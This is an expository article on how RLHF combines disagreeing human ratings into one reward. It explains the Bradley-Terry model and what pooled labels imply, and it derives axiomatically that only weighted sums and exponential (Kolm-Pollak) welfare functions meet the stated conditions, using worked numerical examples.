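# Combining diverse human ratings into one reward: weighted sums and inequality-averse exponential welfare functions

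## How ratings from many people become one reward

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This makes it fluent, but it also reproduces what the text contains, including abuse and falsehoods. Developers therefore add a later phase in which people judge the model's answers and an algorithm shifts the model towards the answers they judged better. They usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls the dominant technique. Human judgements are still used to train the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement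 learning among the training material for Claude Opus 5.

The people who give these judgements often disagree, sometimes through carelessness but also because their preferences differ. One reader may want a short answer and another a thorough one, and a joke that amuses one group may insult another. Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, the reward, so the ratings have to be combined. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of a group, offers many rules for this. The weighted sum adds up everyone's ratings, while the exponential welfare function gives extra weight to the people whom an answer serves worst. Both rules follow from short lists of axioms, and they can give the highest reward to different answers.

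### From judgements to a trained model

Developers usually start by fine-tuning the pretrained model on good example answers. The resulting reference model then writes several responses to each of many prompts. A rater is a person, or a group treated as one, whose judgements are used in training. The rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, though some projects ask for rankings or numerical scores instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparisons, which record only which response a rater prefers, may hide how strongly the rater prefers it.

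No project could collect judgements on every response that a model might ever write. Developers therefore fit a reward model, normally a neural network itself, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Comparisons contain no numbers, so the fitting needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

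P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent. If the reward for y is higher by 1, the probability is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95 per cent. Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the response that the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. The zero point of a rater's scale is therefore one of several things about it that such data leave undetermined.

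In the last stage the language model itself changes. The technical name for it here is the policy, π, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

(average of r(x, y) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Without this KL penalty, training would push the policy towards any response that the imperfect reward model happens to overrate. The problem has an exact solution, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use as their starting point:

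π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The trained model therefore depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, so both matter when choosing a rule for combining ratings.

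*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers repeat this cycle in production, with new comparisons and updated reward models. Some replace part of it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same formula for choices, so it has the same difficulty with disagreement.

### Pooled labels already combine people

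The formulas above have no term for the person who made each judgement. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to correct differences between raters' scales, notes that standard training pools all raters' labels into one dataset and drops the index identifying each rater. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls this practice "anonymous RLHF".

Anonymity is reasonable if there is one right answer that every rater perceives with some error. Whether there is one depends on the raters' role. Coyne points out that raters may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, in which case disagreement is noise that a developer may average away. They may instead supply evidence about facts or about a community's standards. Or they may have some authority of their own as representatives of the public, and then how to combine their judgements is a question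 of fairness. Coyne finds that existing pipelines aggregate judgements in very different ways, and that technical reports often give only partial reasons for the choice, or none.

Suppose that the disagreement is real. Each rater i then has an individual reward r_i, a number that stands for how good rater i finds a response. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write out what the pooled data contain in that case. It is the average of the raters' separate choice probabilities (leaving out the prompt x, which is the same throughout):

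p̄(y, y′) = (1/n) · [σ(r_1(y) − r_1(y′)) + … + σ(r_n(y) − r_n(y′))].

Training then finds the single reward whose probabilities come closest to p̄. Because the logistic curve compresses large differences before the averaging, intense preferences count for hardly more than firm ones, which is an unintended effect of the method. A rater who prefers y by 3 points adds 0.95 to the sum in the brackets, and a rater who prefers it by 30 points adds 1.00.

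Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores a response by how often raters prefer it to the alternatives. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score. If the reward must instead be a linear function of a response's features, it can fail to rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the first, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Ge, Halpern and colleagues.

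Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from well-off families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students, so most comparisons go against answers that mention it. Training then teaches the assistant to leave the grant out, which is slightly convenient for the majority but a heavy loss for the students who needed to know. Averaging the raters' rewards would favour mentioning the grant, because the loss is so much larger than the convenience. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that stronger preferences should always win, because a system that caters to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

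Besides favouring a majority, pooled training can favour a response that no group strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader who judge summaries. The first type gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, yet pooled training ranks the medium summary first, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a random reader prefers it to either of the others 50.3 per cent of the time. When the margin is this small, factors unrelated to anyone's preferences can change the ranking. In another of their examples, with two types of user and three responses, raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other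 two.

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to every continuous model of choice. Processing the labels differently only replaces one implicit rule with another. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the reward model; the fitted reward then follows Copeland's rule, which scores each response by the number of head-to-head majority contests it wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states more generally that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

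### An explicit rule in place of a hidden one

Fitting a reward model involves two separate jobs, generalising from judged responses to new ones and deciding how to combine the people who judged them. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, observed that research had attended almost exclusively to generalising. A proposal from the same year gives each job its own step. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues suggest a reward model that receives, besides the prompt and the response, a list of features f_i describing rater i. It learns to predict that rater's own rating, r_i = ψ(x, f_i, y). The developers then assemble a large sample of feature lists, f_1 to f_N, which represents the population that the system will affect. For each response the model predicts the rating of every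 member of this sample, and a welfare function W turns the list of ratings into one number, the collective reward:

ϱ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f_1, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y)).

Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before, with ϱ as the reward.

The simulated raters need not match the people who did the labelling. In the college example, the sample could include low-income students in their true proportion even if few of them had given feedback, as long as those few were enough for the model to learn what such students want. If the developers leave out the features, ψ reduces to the ordinary reward model, as Conitzer and colleagues remark, and the aggregation is hidden again.

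The combined reward depends heavily on how well ψ predicts people's ratings. Raters could give comparisons, rankings or plain-language comments, which a second language model would translate into numerical ratings for training ψ. The authors hope ψ could then simulate people outside the training data, as long as they resemble people in it. Their position paper reports no experiments, but models of this kind exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes several recent reward models that adapt to individual raters or groups, some of which take information about the rater as input.

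Conitzer and colleagues also describe a way to combine people's judgments earlier, before the reward model is trained. A jury ranks the responses to a prompt, a rule merges these rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. Such a rule is ordinal because it uses only each juror's order of preference, whereas W is cardinal because it uses the numbers themselves. Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 applies to ordinal rules that accept any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options using only how people order those two. With three or more options, the only such rule that always returns a consistent ranking is one that makes a single person a dictator. Cardinal rules can escape the theorem because they use more information, but they need ratings that are comparable across people, so that one rater's 4 bears a known relation to another's.

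The proposal leaves W open. The weighted sum is

W = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_n r_n,

with a fixed weight w_i for each rater. Equal weights of 1/n make it the plain average, which Shirali and colleagues adopt as the goal of alignment; *The Sign Estimator* (2025) likewise aims at a reward that adds up users' utilities. The exponential welfare function is

W = (1/α) · log[(exp(α r_1) + exp(α r_2) + … + exp(α r_n)) / n],

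which economists know as the Kolm-Pollak function. The inequality parameter α sets how it treats unequal ratings. Negative values favour the worst off, and values near 0 bring it close to the plain average.

### Three raters and three responses

Suppose that three raters judge three responses to the same prompt, and that for the moment their scales have the same meaning.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Plain average |
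|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Two raters like response A a lot and the third dislikes it, all three mildly like B, and C falls in between. If rater 3's reward for A fell from −2 to −8, every rater's ranking would stay the same, so an ordinal rule would give the same result. But the average for A would drop from 2 to 0, below the averages for B and C.

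With the table's figures as they stand, the plain average ranks A first, then C, then B, while another defensible rule gives the reverse order.

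## The axioms and the two functions that satisfy them

The exponential function with α = −1 produces the reverse order. It gives B a collective reward of 1, C a reward of 0.90 and A a reward of −0.91. These figures alone cannot settle which rule to adopt, because the choice depends on whether one cares more about the total or about rater 3. Economists therefore debate such rules in terms of axioms, which are general conditions that a collective ranking should meet whatever the ratings are. Most people find an axiom easier to judge than a formula, and a handful of axioms can narrow the choice to one family of formulas.

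We assume, as in the example, that all raters share one scale. The economist Hervé Moulin, in a textbook on fair division, finds this kind of assumption more convincing in some cases than in others. The distance from a person's home to a public facility is an objective fact, but nobody can measure a taste for cake or art on a common scale. Ratings of a chatbot's jokes are surely more like tastes than distances. Still, the axioms are easiest to understand on a shared scale, so we start there before asking how much of them still holds without one.

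Let r = (r_1, …, r_n) be the rewards that one response receives from the n raters, and let s be the rewards of another response. We write r ≽ s if the first response is collectively at least as good as the second, r ≻ s if it is better, and r ~ s if they are equally good. This notation assumes that only the rewards matter when comparing responses. A theorem in *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this assumption. Suppose a method of ranking three or more outcomes respects unanimous preferences, compares any two outcomes using only people's evaluations of those two, and is continuous in a sense defined below. Then a single continuous function of the individual evaluations reproduces all of the method's rankings. The axioms narrow down what this function, written W here, can be.

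### Six conditions on a collective ranking

Monotonicity means that a response improves if some raters like it more and nobody likes it less:

if r_i ≥ s_i for every rater i, and r_k > s_k for at least one rater k, then r ≻ s.

If rater 1's reward for response A rises from 4 to 5 and the other raters' rewards stay the same, A must rank higher than before. The minimum rule, which scores a response by its lowest reward, fails this test because A's lowest reward is still −2. It satisfies a weaker version that applies only when every rater's reward rises. Measures of inequality can fail even the weaker version. Hall and colleagues compare two outcomes for two people, one with costs of 1 and 2 and the other with costs of 3 and 3. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, ranks the second outcome as better because it is equal, although both people's costs are higher.

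Monotonicity takes the individual rewards at face value. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that unanimity is authoritative only if everyone concerned has a voice, understands the issue, and preferably judges by their own interests. A rater might mark an answer down because it helps a group he dislikes, and monotonicity would then count his dislike against the answer. D'Aspremont and Gevers mention the possibility of cleaning up preferences before combining them, which would leave the axiom unchanged.

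Symmetry, or anonymity, means that it does not matter which rater gave which reward. If π is any reordering of the raters, then

(r_1, …, r_n) ~ (r_π(1), …, r_π(n)).

Under this axiom, the rewards 4, 4 and −2 are as good as −2, 4 and 4. Hall and colleagues treat it as optional because some people may have a prior claim. When developers drop it for model ratings, the usual reason is that one "rater" represents a thousand people and another represents ten. They can instead keep the axiom by entering each group's reward once per member.

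Continuity prevents tiny changes in rewards from causing large changes in the ranking. If a sequence of reward lists approaches r, and each list in the sequence is at least as good as s, then r must be at least as good as s. Likewise, if each list is at most as good as s, then r must be too. Leximin, a rule that compares the lowest rewards of two responses and looks at the next lowest only if those tie, breaks this condition. It ranks (0, 5, 5) above (0, 1, 1), but ranks (−0.001, 5, 5) below it. Since a reward model only estimates what raters think, an error of a thousandth is always likely. Such errors can also flip rankings near a tie under a continuous rule, but as Hall and colleagues note, only between outcomes that are almost equally good. Continuity also allows a numerical function to represent the ranking, which Boadway and Bruce (1984) give in *Social Welfare Orderings* as a more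 basic reason for the axiom. No such function exists for leximin, so leximin could not serve as a reward.

Separability concerns raters who are indifferent. Suppose that rater 3 gives the same reward c to both responses. The comparison should then depend on the other two raters only, whatever c is:

(r_1, r_2, c) ≽ (s_1, s_2, c) exactly when (r_1, r_2, d) ≽ (s_1, s_2, d).

With more raters, the same holds for any group of indifferent ones. D'Aspremont and Gevers see a practical advantage in this, because nobody has to settle exactly who belongs to the population as long as it includes everyone with an interest in the matter. This is useful for a model with millions of users, most of whom have no stake in, for example, how it answers a question about Hungarian tax law.

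An egalitarian might object that rater 3's reward matters because it determines who is worst off. For example, a rank-weighted sum could multiply the lowest reward by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1. We can use it to compare (0, 8, c) with (3, 3, c), where c is rater 3's reward. If c is −1, the scores are 5 and 6, so (3, 3, c) wins. If c is 10, the scores are 26 and 25, so (0, 8, c) wins. Rater 3 is indifferent in both cases, but their reward changes the result because the weights on the other two raters depend on rater 3's rank. This may seem sensible to someone who regards inequality as a relation among all members of a group, but someone who thinks each person's claim depends only on how that person fares will favor separability.

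Invariance to a common shift means that adding the same number t to every reward, for every rater and every response, leaves the ranking alone:

r ≽ s exactly when (r_1 + t, …, r_n + t) ≽ (s_1 + t, …, s_n + t).

Adding the same constant to every reward, as when a project relabels its 1-to-7 scale as −3 to 3, should not change how the responses rank. This shift axiom has ethical content if zero means something, for example if negative rewards stand for harm. A developer might then want to double every negative reward before adding up. Under that rule, C beats A by 4.5 to 4. After 2 is added to every reward, none is negative, and A wins by 12 to 10.5. The shift axiom therefore excludes all rules of this kind. A much more demanding axiom would require the ranking to stay the same even when a different constant is added to each rater's rewards, and only sums satisfy it.

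The transfer principle goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. If rater i is better off than rater j, then moving an amount δ > 0 from i to j improves the outcome, provided that they do not change places:

if r_i − δ ≥ r_j + δ, the list with r_i − δ and r_j + δ in place of r_i and r_j is better than r.

Raters can't hand ratings to each other, so the principle compares two responses whose rewards differ in this way. Moving 2 points from rater 1 to rater 3 turns A's rewards of (4, 4, −2) into (2, 4, 0), and a response with those rewards should be better than A. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) uses a weak version, in which such a transfer never makes things worse. The plain sum satisfies the weak version but not the strict one, in which the transfer must make things better. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues,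 2024) gives an example with two equally large parties and three alternatives, whose rewards are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The rewards sum to 1 in every case, so the plain sum does not favor the compromise. From here on, "transfer principle" means the strict version.

The transfer principle is the most contested of the six axioms. People usually defend it with an argument about money that does not carry over to rewards. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe a simple utilitarian doctrine in which each person's utility depends on income, each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, and society should maximise the sum of utilities. Someone who holds this doctrine favours transfers of income from rich to poor but is indifferent to transfers of utility, because the utilities already account for the diminishing value of money. If r_i truly measures how good a response is for rater i, the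 transfer principle needs a further reason, such as the belief that people who are badly served have a stronger claim to improvement.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed the exponential function for reward models in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, appealing to axioms with these same six themes.

### Separability turns the ranking into a sum

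A theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1960, and that W. M. Gorman extended in 1968, supplies the first step. With three or more raters, continuity, monotonicity and separability together imply that there are continuous, increasing functions g_1, …, g_n such that

r ≽ s exactly when g_1(r_1) + … + g_n(r_n) ≥ g_1(s_1) + … + g_n(s_n).

Each function g_i converts rater i's reward into a contribution to the collective good, and the contributions simply add up.

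The proof uses trade-offs between raters to build a scale of value. We start with all three raters at 0 and find the number p for which (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, p, 0). Rater 2's rise from 0 to p is then worth as much as rater 1's rise from 0 to 1. We then find q for which (1, p, 0) ~ (0, q, 0), so rater 2's rise from p to q is worth the same amount again. Repeating this gives a sequence of ratings for rater 2 separated by equal steps of value, and g_2 assigns them the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. Continuity allows the steps to be as small as necessary.

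The marks are useful only if measuring with a different rater gives the same ones, and separability ensures that it does. Suppose that a rise by rater 3 from 0 to b is worth as much as rater 1's step, so (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 0, b). Rater 2 has the same reward in both lists, so by separability the lists stay tied if that reward becomes p, which gives (1, p, 0) ~ (0, p, b). But (1, p, 0) also ties with (0, q, 0), so (0, q, 0) ~ (0, p, b). Rater 2's step from p to q is therefore worth the same as rater 3's step from 0 to b, and measuring with rater 3 gives the same mark q as measuring with rater 1.

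This check is impossible with only two raters. D'Aspremont and Gevers observe that separability then adds nothing to monotonicity, because when one rater is indifferent, the other already decides. For example, the rule that counts the lower of two rewards twice and the higher one once is continuous, monotonic and symmetric, but no pair of functions g_1 and g_2 can reproduce it. A point from rater 1 would have to be worth twice as much as a point from rater 2 whenever rater 1 has the lower reward, and half as much whenever rater 1 has the higher one.

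### Shifts leave straight lines and exponentials

The theorem also determines the functions g_i up to multiplying all of them by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. Because this leaves so little freedom, the shift axiom greatly narrows the possible g_i.

Add t to every reward. By the shift axiom the ranking stays the same, so the functions g_i(x + t) represent it just as well as the functions g_i(x) do. They can therefore differ only in the permitted way:

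g_i(x + t) = a(t) · g_i(x) + b_i(t).

The factor a(t) is positive and has no subscript i, because it is the same for all raters. Choose the constants so that g_i(0) = 0. Putting x = 0 into the equation shows that b_i(t) = g_i(t), and it becomes

g_i(x + t) = a(t) · g_i(x) + g_i(t).

Shifting by t and then by u is the same as shifting by t + u, so a(t + u) = a(t) · a(u). The only continuous positive functions with this property are a(t) = exp(αt), where α is a constant. There are two cases.

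If α = 0, then a(t) is always 1 and g_i(x + t) = g_i(x) + g_i(t). A continuous function with this additive property is a straight line through the origin, so g_i(x) = w_i x, and w_i > 0 because of monotonicity.

If α is not 0, use the fact that x + t and t + x are the same number. Exchanging x and t on the right-hand side must then make no difference, so

a(t) · g_i(x) + g_i(t) = a(x) · g_i(t) + g_i(x), or g_i(x) · [a(t) − 1] = g_i(t) · [a(x) − 1].

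Hold t fixed at any value other than 0. Then g_i(x) is a constant multiple of a(x) − 1, that is, of exp(αx) − 1. With the constant written so that the function increases, the result is

g_i(x) = w_i · (exp(αx) − 1) / α, with w_i > 0.

As α approaches 0, this expression approaches w_i x, so the straight line belongs to the same family. The only rankings that satisfy continuity, monotonicity, separability and the shift axiom are therefore those given by a weighted sum or a weighted exponential.

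All raters must have the same α because they share the factor a(t). If their α values differed, adding the same constant to every rater's reward could reverse a decision. Suppose rater 1 contributes 1 − exp(−x), which corresponds to α = −1, while rater 2's reward enters the sum unchanged. If both start at 0, raising rater 1's reward by 1 and lowering rater 2's by 0.5 increases the sum, since the gain is 0.63 and the loss is 0.50. If both start at 3, the same change decreases the sum, since the gain is only 0.03 and the loss is still 0.50.

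### Equal weights and a negative α

Symmetry removes the weights. The lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must tie, which is possible only if w_1 = w_2, and the same argument applies to every other pair of raters. This leaves the plain sum and the average of (exp(α r_i) − 1)/α. If F is that average, then (1/α) · log(1 + αF) increases with F, so it ranks responses in the same order. Since 1 + αF is the average of exp(α r_i), this expression is the exponential welfare function W. Because of the logarithm, W rises by exactly t if every reward rises by t, and W = c if all raters give a response the same reward c. For unequal rewards, W is therefore their equal-rating equivalent, the rating that would be as good collectively if every rater gave it. The axioms concern only the order of responses, so F and W both satisfy them. But training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between rewards,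 so choosing W over F is a further decision that the six axioms don't settle.

The sign of α remains open, and the transfer principle settles it. Let rater i have reward x and rater j a lower reward y, and move δ points from i to j. With g(x) = (exp(αx) − 1)/α, the ratio of what the sum loses to what it gains is

[g(x) − g(x − δ)] / [g(y + δ) − g(y)] = exp(α · (x − y − δ)).

The raters do not change places, so x − y − δ is positive. The ratio of loss to gain is therefore below 1, and the transfer raises W, exactly when α is negative. In the example that turned (4, 4, −2) into (2, 4, 0), x − y − δ is 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. At α = −1 the loss is exp(−4) times the gain, or about 2 per cent of it, and W rises from −0.91 to 0.96. The plain average is 2 before and after. At α = 1, W falls from 3.60 to 3.04, because inequality raises W when α is positive.

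The transfer principle rules out unequal weights even without symmetry. With weights, the ratio above gets an extra factor w_i/w_j. When two raters have nearly equal ratings, the exponential part is close to 1, so the transfer increases welfare only if w_i is no larger than w_j. Since either rater could have the slightly higher rating, the weights must be equal. A developer who wants both unequal weights and the transfer principle has to apply the principle to the individual people behind each group's rating.

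Several economists derived these functions in different ways. *Inequality and welfare*, an axiomatic paper on measuring inequality, credits Serge-Christophe Kolm's 1976 work with the characterisation of the exponential measure and also cites Robert Pollak's 1971 work, hence the name Kolm-Pollak. D'Aspremont and Gevers attribute the formulas that follow from separability to Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, whose papers include *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions* (1982). Sign conventions differ across this literature; for example, Fleurbaey and Zambrano write −exp(−αy), so their positive α corresponds to a negative α here.

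### What singles out the weighted sum

Adding one more axiom, invariance to a common rescaling, singles out the weighted sum, which has so far appeared only as the special case α = 0. Under this axiom, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking, as when a project converts a 10-point scale to a 100-point one.

The exponential function fails this test. At α = −1 it prefers B (1, 1, 1) to C (2.5, 2, 0). If all rewards are halved, it prefers C, whose collective reward is 0.60 compared with 0.50 for B. Halving the rewards has the same effect on the ranking as halving α. The effect of the inequality parameter therefore depends on the unit of the scale, and someone who chose α = −1 for a 10-point scale would have to change it to −0.1 after converting to a 100-point scale. Otherwise the function would become far more averse to inequality even though nobody's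 opinion had changed.

The weights w_i need no such correction. D'Aspremont and Gevers state the corresponding result for three or more raters. If a ranking satisfies continuity, monotonicity, separability and a mild symmetry condition, and is invariant to both common shifts and common rescalings, then it is a weighted sum with positive weights. Every such sum also satisfies these axioms, so they do not determine the weights, and deciding whose rewards should count for more requires a separate argument. John Harsanyi's theorem about choices with uncertain outcomes leads to the same formula without using either kind of invariance.

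### Rescaling without shifting: the power family

What happens if a rule has to survive common rescalings but not common shifts? For positive rewards the answer follows from the derivation above. Write each reward as r_i = exp(u_i). Multiplying all the rewards by a constant adds a constant to all the u_i, so the same reasoning applies with u_i in place of r_i, and the exponentials of u_i turn into powers of r_i. With symmetry the result is

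W = [(r_1^(1−η) + … + r_n^(1−η)) / n]^(1/(1−η)),

which becomes the geometric mean at η = 1. Economists call this family isoelastic or name it after Anthony Atkinson, who used it in 1970 to measure income inequality. At η = 0 it is the plain average, and any η above 0 satisfies the transfer principle. The family has already reached language models: Zhong and colleagues report that Bakker and colleagues used it in 2022 to fine-tune models towards statements on which people could agree.

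In the power family, the relative value of helping two people depends on the ratio of their levels. Fleurbaey and Zambrano explain that at η = 3, giving one person a dollar is worthwhile even if it costs someone twice as rich 2³ = 8 dollars. With the exponential function, the relative value depends on the difference between their levels instead. At α = −1, a small gain for one rater justifies a loss 2.7 times as large for a rater who is 1 point ahead, wherever the two are on the scale.

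Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite surveys in which people's choices between income distributions implied an average η of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in Ontario. They warn that the presentation affects which value seems reasonable, and propose asking instead how much one of two people with equal incomes may lose to make the other infinitely rich. If η is 1 or less, that person may lose everything. At η = 2 they must keep at least half their income, and at η = 3 about 70 per cent. These judgements are about income, however, and offer little guidance on how unequal the ratings of a chatbot's answer may be.

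The power family also requires positive rewards, but rewards for language models can be negative. Response A has a reward of −2, which has no real logarithm. A developer could add a constant to make all rewards positive, but the choice of constant affects the ranking, and comparison data do not determine it. For instance, the geometric mean orders responses by the product of their rewards. Adding 3 to every reward in the example gives products of 49 for A, 64 for B and 82.5 for C, so C ranks first and A last. Adding 10 instead gives 1,568, 1,331 and 1,500, so A ranks first.

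Defining the powers separately for negative rewards does not help either, because invariance to rescaling would force the same exponent on both sides of zero. That exponent would have to be below 1 for transfers to be an improvement among positive rewards, and above 1 for them to be an improvement among negative rewards. So no additive rule that works for all numbers can satisfy both the rescaling axiom and the transfer principle.

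Rescaling invariance can also be questioned on ethical grounds. It is hard to dispute when only the unit changes, but W responds identically to a new unit and to a real change in how well off everyone is. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject the axiom for that reason. Hospitals, for example, normally treat the sickest patients first, but emergency guidelines tell them to save as many lives as possible. Echenique and colleagues therefore construct rules that resemble the plain average when overall welfare is low and the minimum rule when it is high, as well as rules that do the opposite. The shift axiom is open to the same objection, since it requires people to trade off gains and losses the same way at −5 as at 5. The objection has less force for model ratings as long as their zero point is only a convention.

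### The axioms side by side

With three or more raters, no rule satisfies both the six axioms and invariance to a common rescaling. The first steps of the derivation leave only linear and exponential functions. Rescaling rules out the exponentials, and linear functions violate the transfer principle. Each rule discussed above drops a different condition. Dropping the transfer principle gives the plain sum, and dropping rescaling gives the exponential function. The power family is not invariant to common shifts and works only for positive rewards. Leximin meets every condition except continuity.

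The rank-weighted sum with weights 3, 2 and 1 violates separability but satisfies the other axioms. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if separability has to hold only among lists in which the raters are in the same order from worst off to best off, the remaining axioms lead to rank-weighted sums whose weights never increase from the worst-off rater to the best-off one. A developer who wants to favour badly served raters without adjusting a parameter to the unit of the scale might reasonably prefer such a sum to the exponential function. However, raters who are indifferent between two responses can then determine which one wins.

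The table compares the weighted sum, the plain sum and the exponential function on a shared scale, with a counterexample for each axiom that a function fails. The weighted sum has weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the exponential function has α = −1.

| Axiom | Weighted sum | Plain sum | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | No: (1, 0, 0) scores 2, but (0, 1, 0) scores 1 | Yes | Yes |
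| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer principle | No: (2, 0, 0) scores 4, but (1, 1, 0) scores 3 | No: (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both score 2 | Yes |
| Common rescaling | Yes | Yes | No: (1, 1, 1) beats (2.5, 2, 0), but (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) loses to (1.25, 1, 0) |

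## How the exponential function treats unequal ratings

The six axioms fix the sign of α but leave its size open, and the size can decide which response wins. In the running example, the exponential function gives these collective rewards:

| α | A (4, 4, −2) | B (1, 1, 1) | C (2.5, 2, 0) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | A, C, B |
| −0.1 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.44 | A, C, B |
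| −0.3 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.32 | C, B, A |
| −1 | −0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 | B, C, A |
| −∞ (minimum) | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | B, C, A |

Going down the table, A has the highest value until α reaches about −0.14, then C does until about −0.82, and then B does. B stays at 1, while the other two fall as α becomes more negative. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), which uses the same formula to combine a model's errors on different training examples, proves that the result always moves in the same direction as the parameter.

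### One rating in place of several

Each figure in the table is the equal-rating equivalent of a response's three ratings. To derive it, recall that rater i contributes g(r_i) = (exp(α r_i) − 1)/α to the collective good. If all n raters gave the same rating E, they would contribute n · g(E) together. Setting this equal to the actual total gives

n · g(E) = g(r_1) + … + g(r_n).

The constants cancel, so exp(αE) equals the average of exp(α r_i). Taking logarithms and dividing by α shows that E has the same formula as W.

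At α = −0.3, three ratings of 0.71 are as good as A's ratings of 4, 4 and −2. A's plain average is 2, so someone who adopts this α would accept an average 1.29 points lower to make the ratings equal. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial for health economists, recommends looking at this difference because the parameter itself is hard to interpret. Planners apply the same idea to distances. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) uses the uniform distance that would be as good for residents collectively as the unequal distances they actually travel.

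### Variance and the weight of each rater

When α is close to 0, the equivalent depends almost entirely on the average m of the ratings and their variance v, the average squared distance from m. By the shift property, W equals m plus the equivalent of the deviations r_i − m:

W = m + (1/α) · log(average of exp(α(r_i − m))).

For small z, exp(z) is about 1 + z + z²/2. The deviations average 0, so the average inside the logarithm is about 1 + α²v/2. Since log(1 + u) is about u for small u,

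W ≈ m + (α/2) · v.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a similar approximation, the average with a penalty for variance. The variance is 8 for A and 1.17 for C, so at α = −0.1 the approximation gives 1.60 for A and 1.44 for C, close to the exact values of 1.58 and 1.44. It is less accurate for A at α = −1, where it gives −2 and the exact value is −0.91.

The approximation also penalizes a rating far above the others as much as one equally far below them. Ratings of (0, 0, 6) have the same average and variance as A's, so the approximation also scores them at −2 when α = −1. This ranks them below (0, 0, 0), although one rater is happier and nobody is less happy. The exact function gives (0, 0, 6) a score of 0.40. Subtracting a variance penalty from the average as a shortcut can therefore break monotonicity.

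The exact treatment of each rater follows from the derivative of W. If rater i's reward rises by a small amount, W rises by that amount times

exp(α r_i) / [exp(α r_1) + … + exp(α r_n)].

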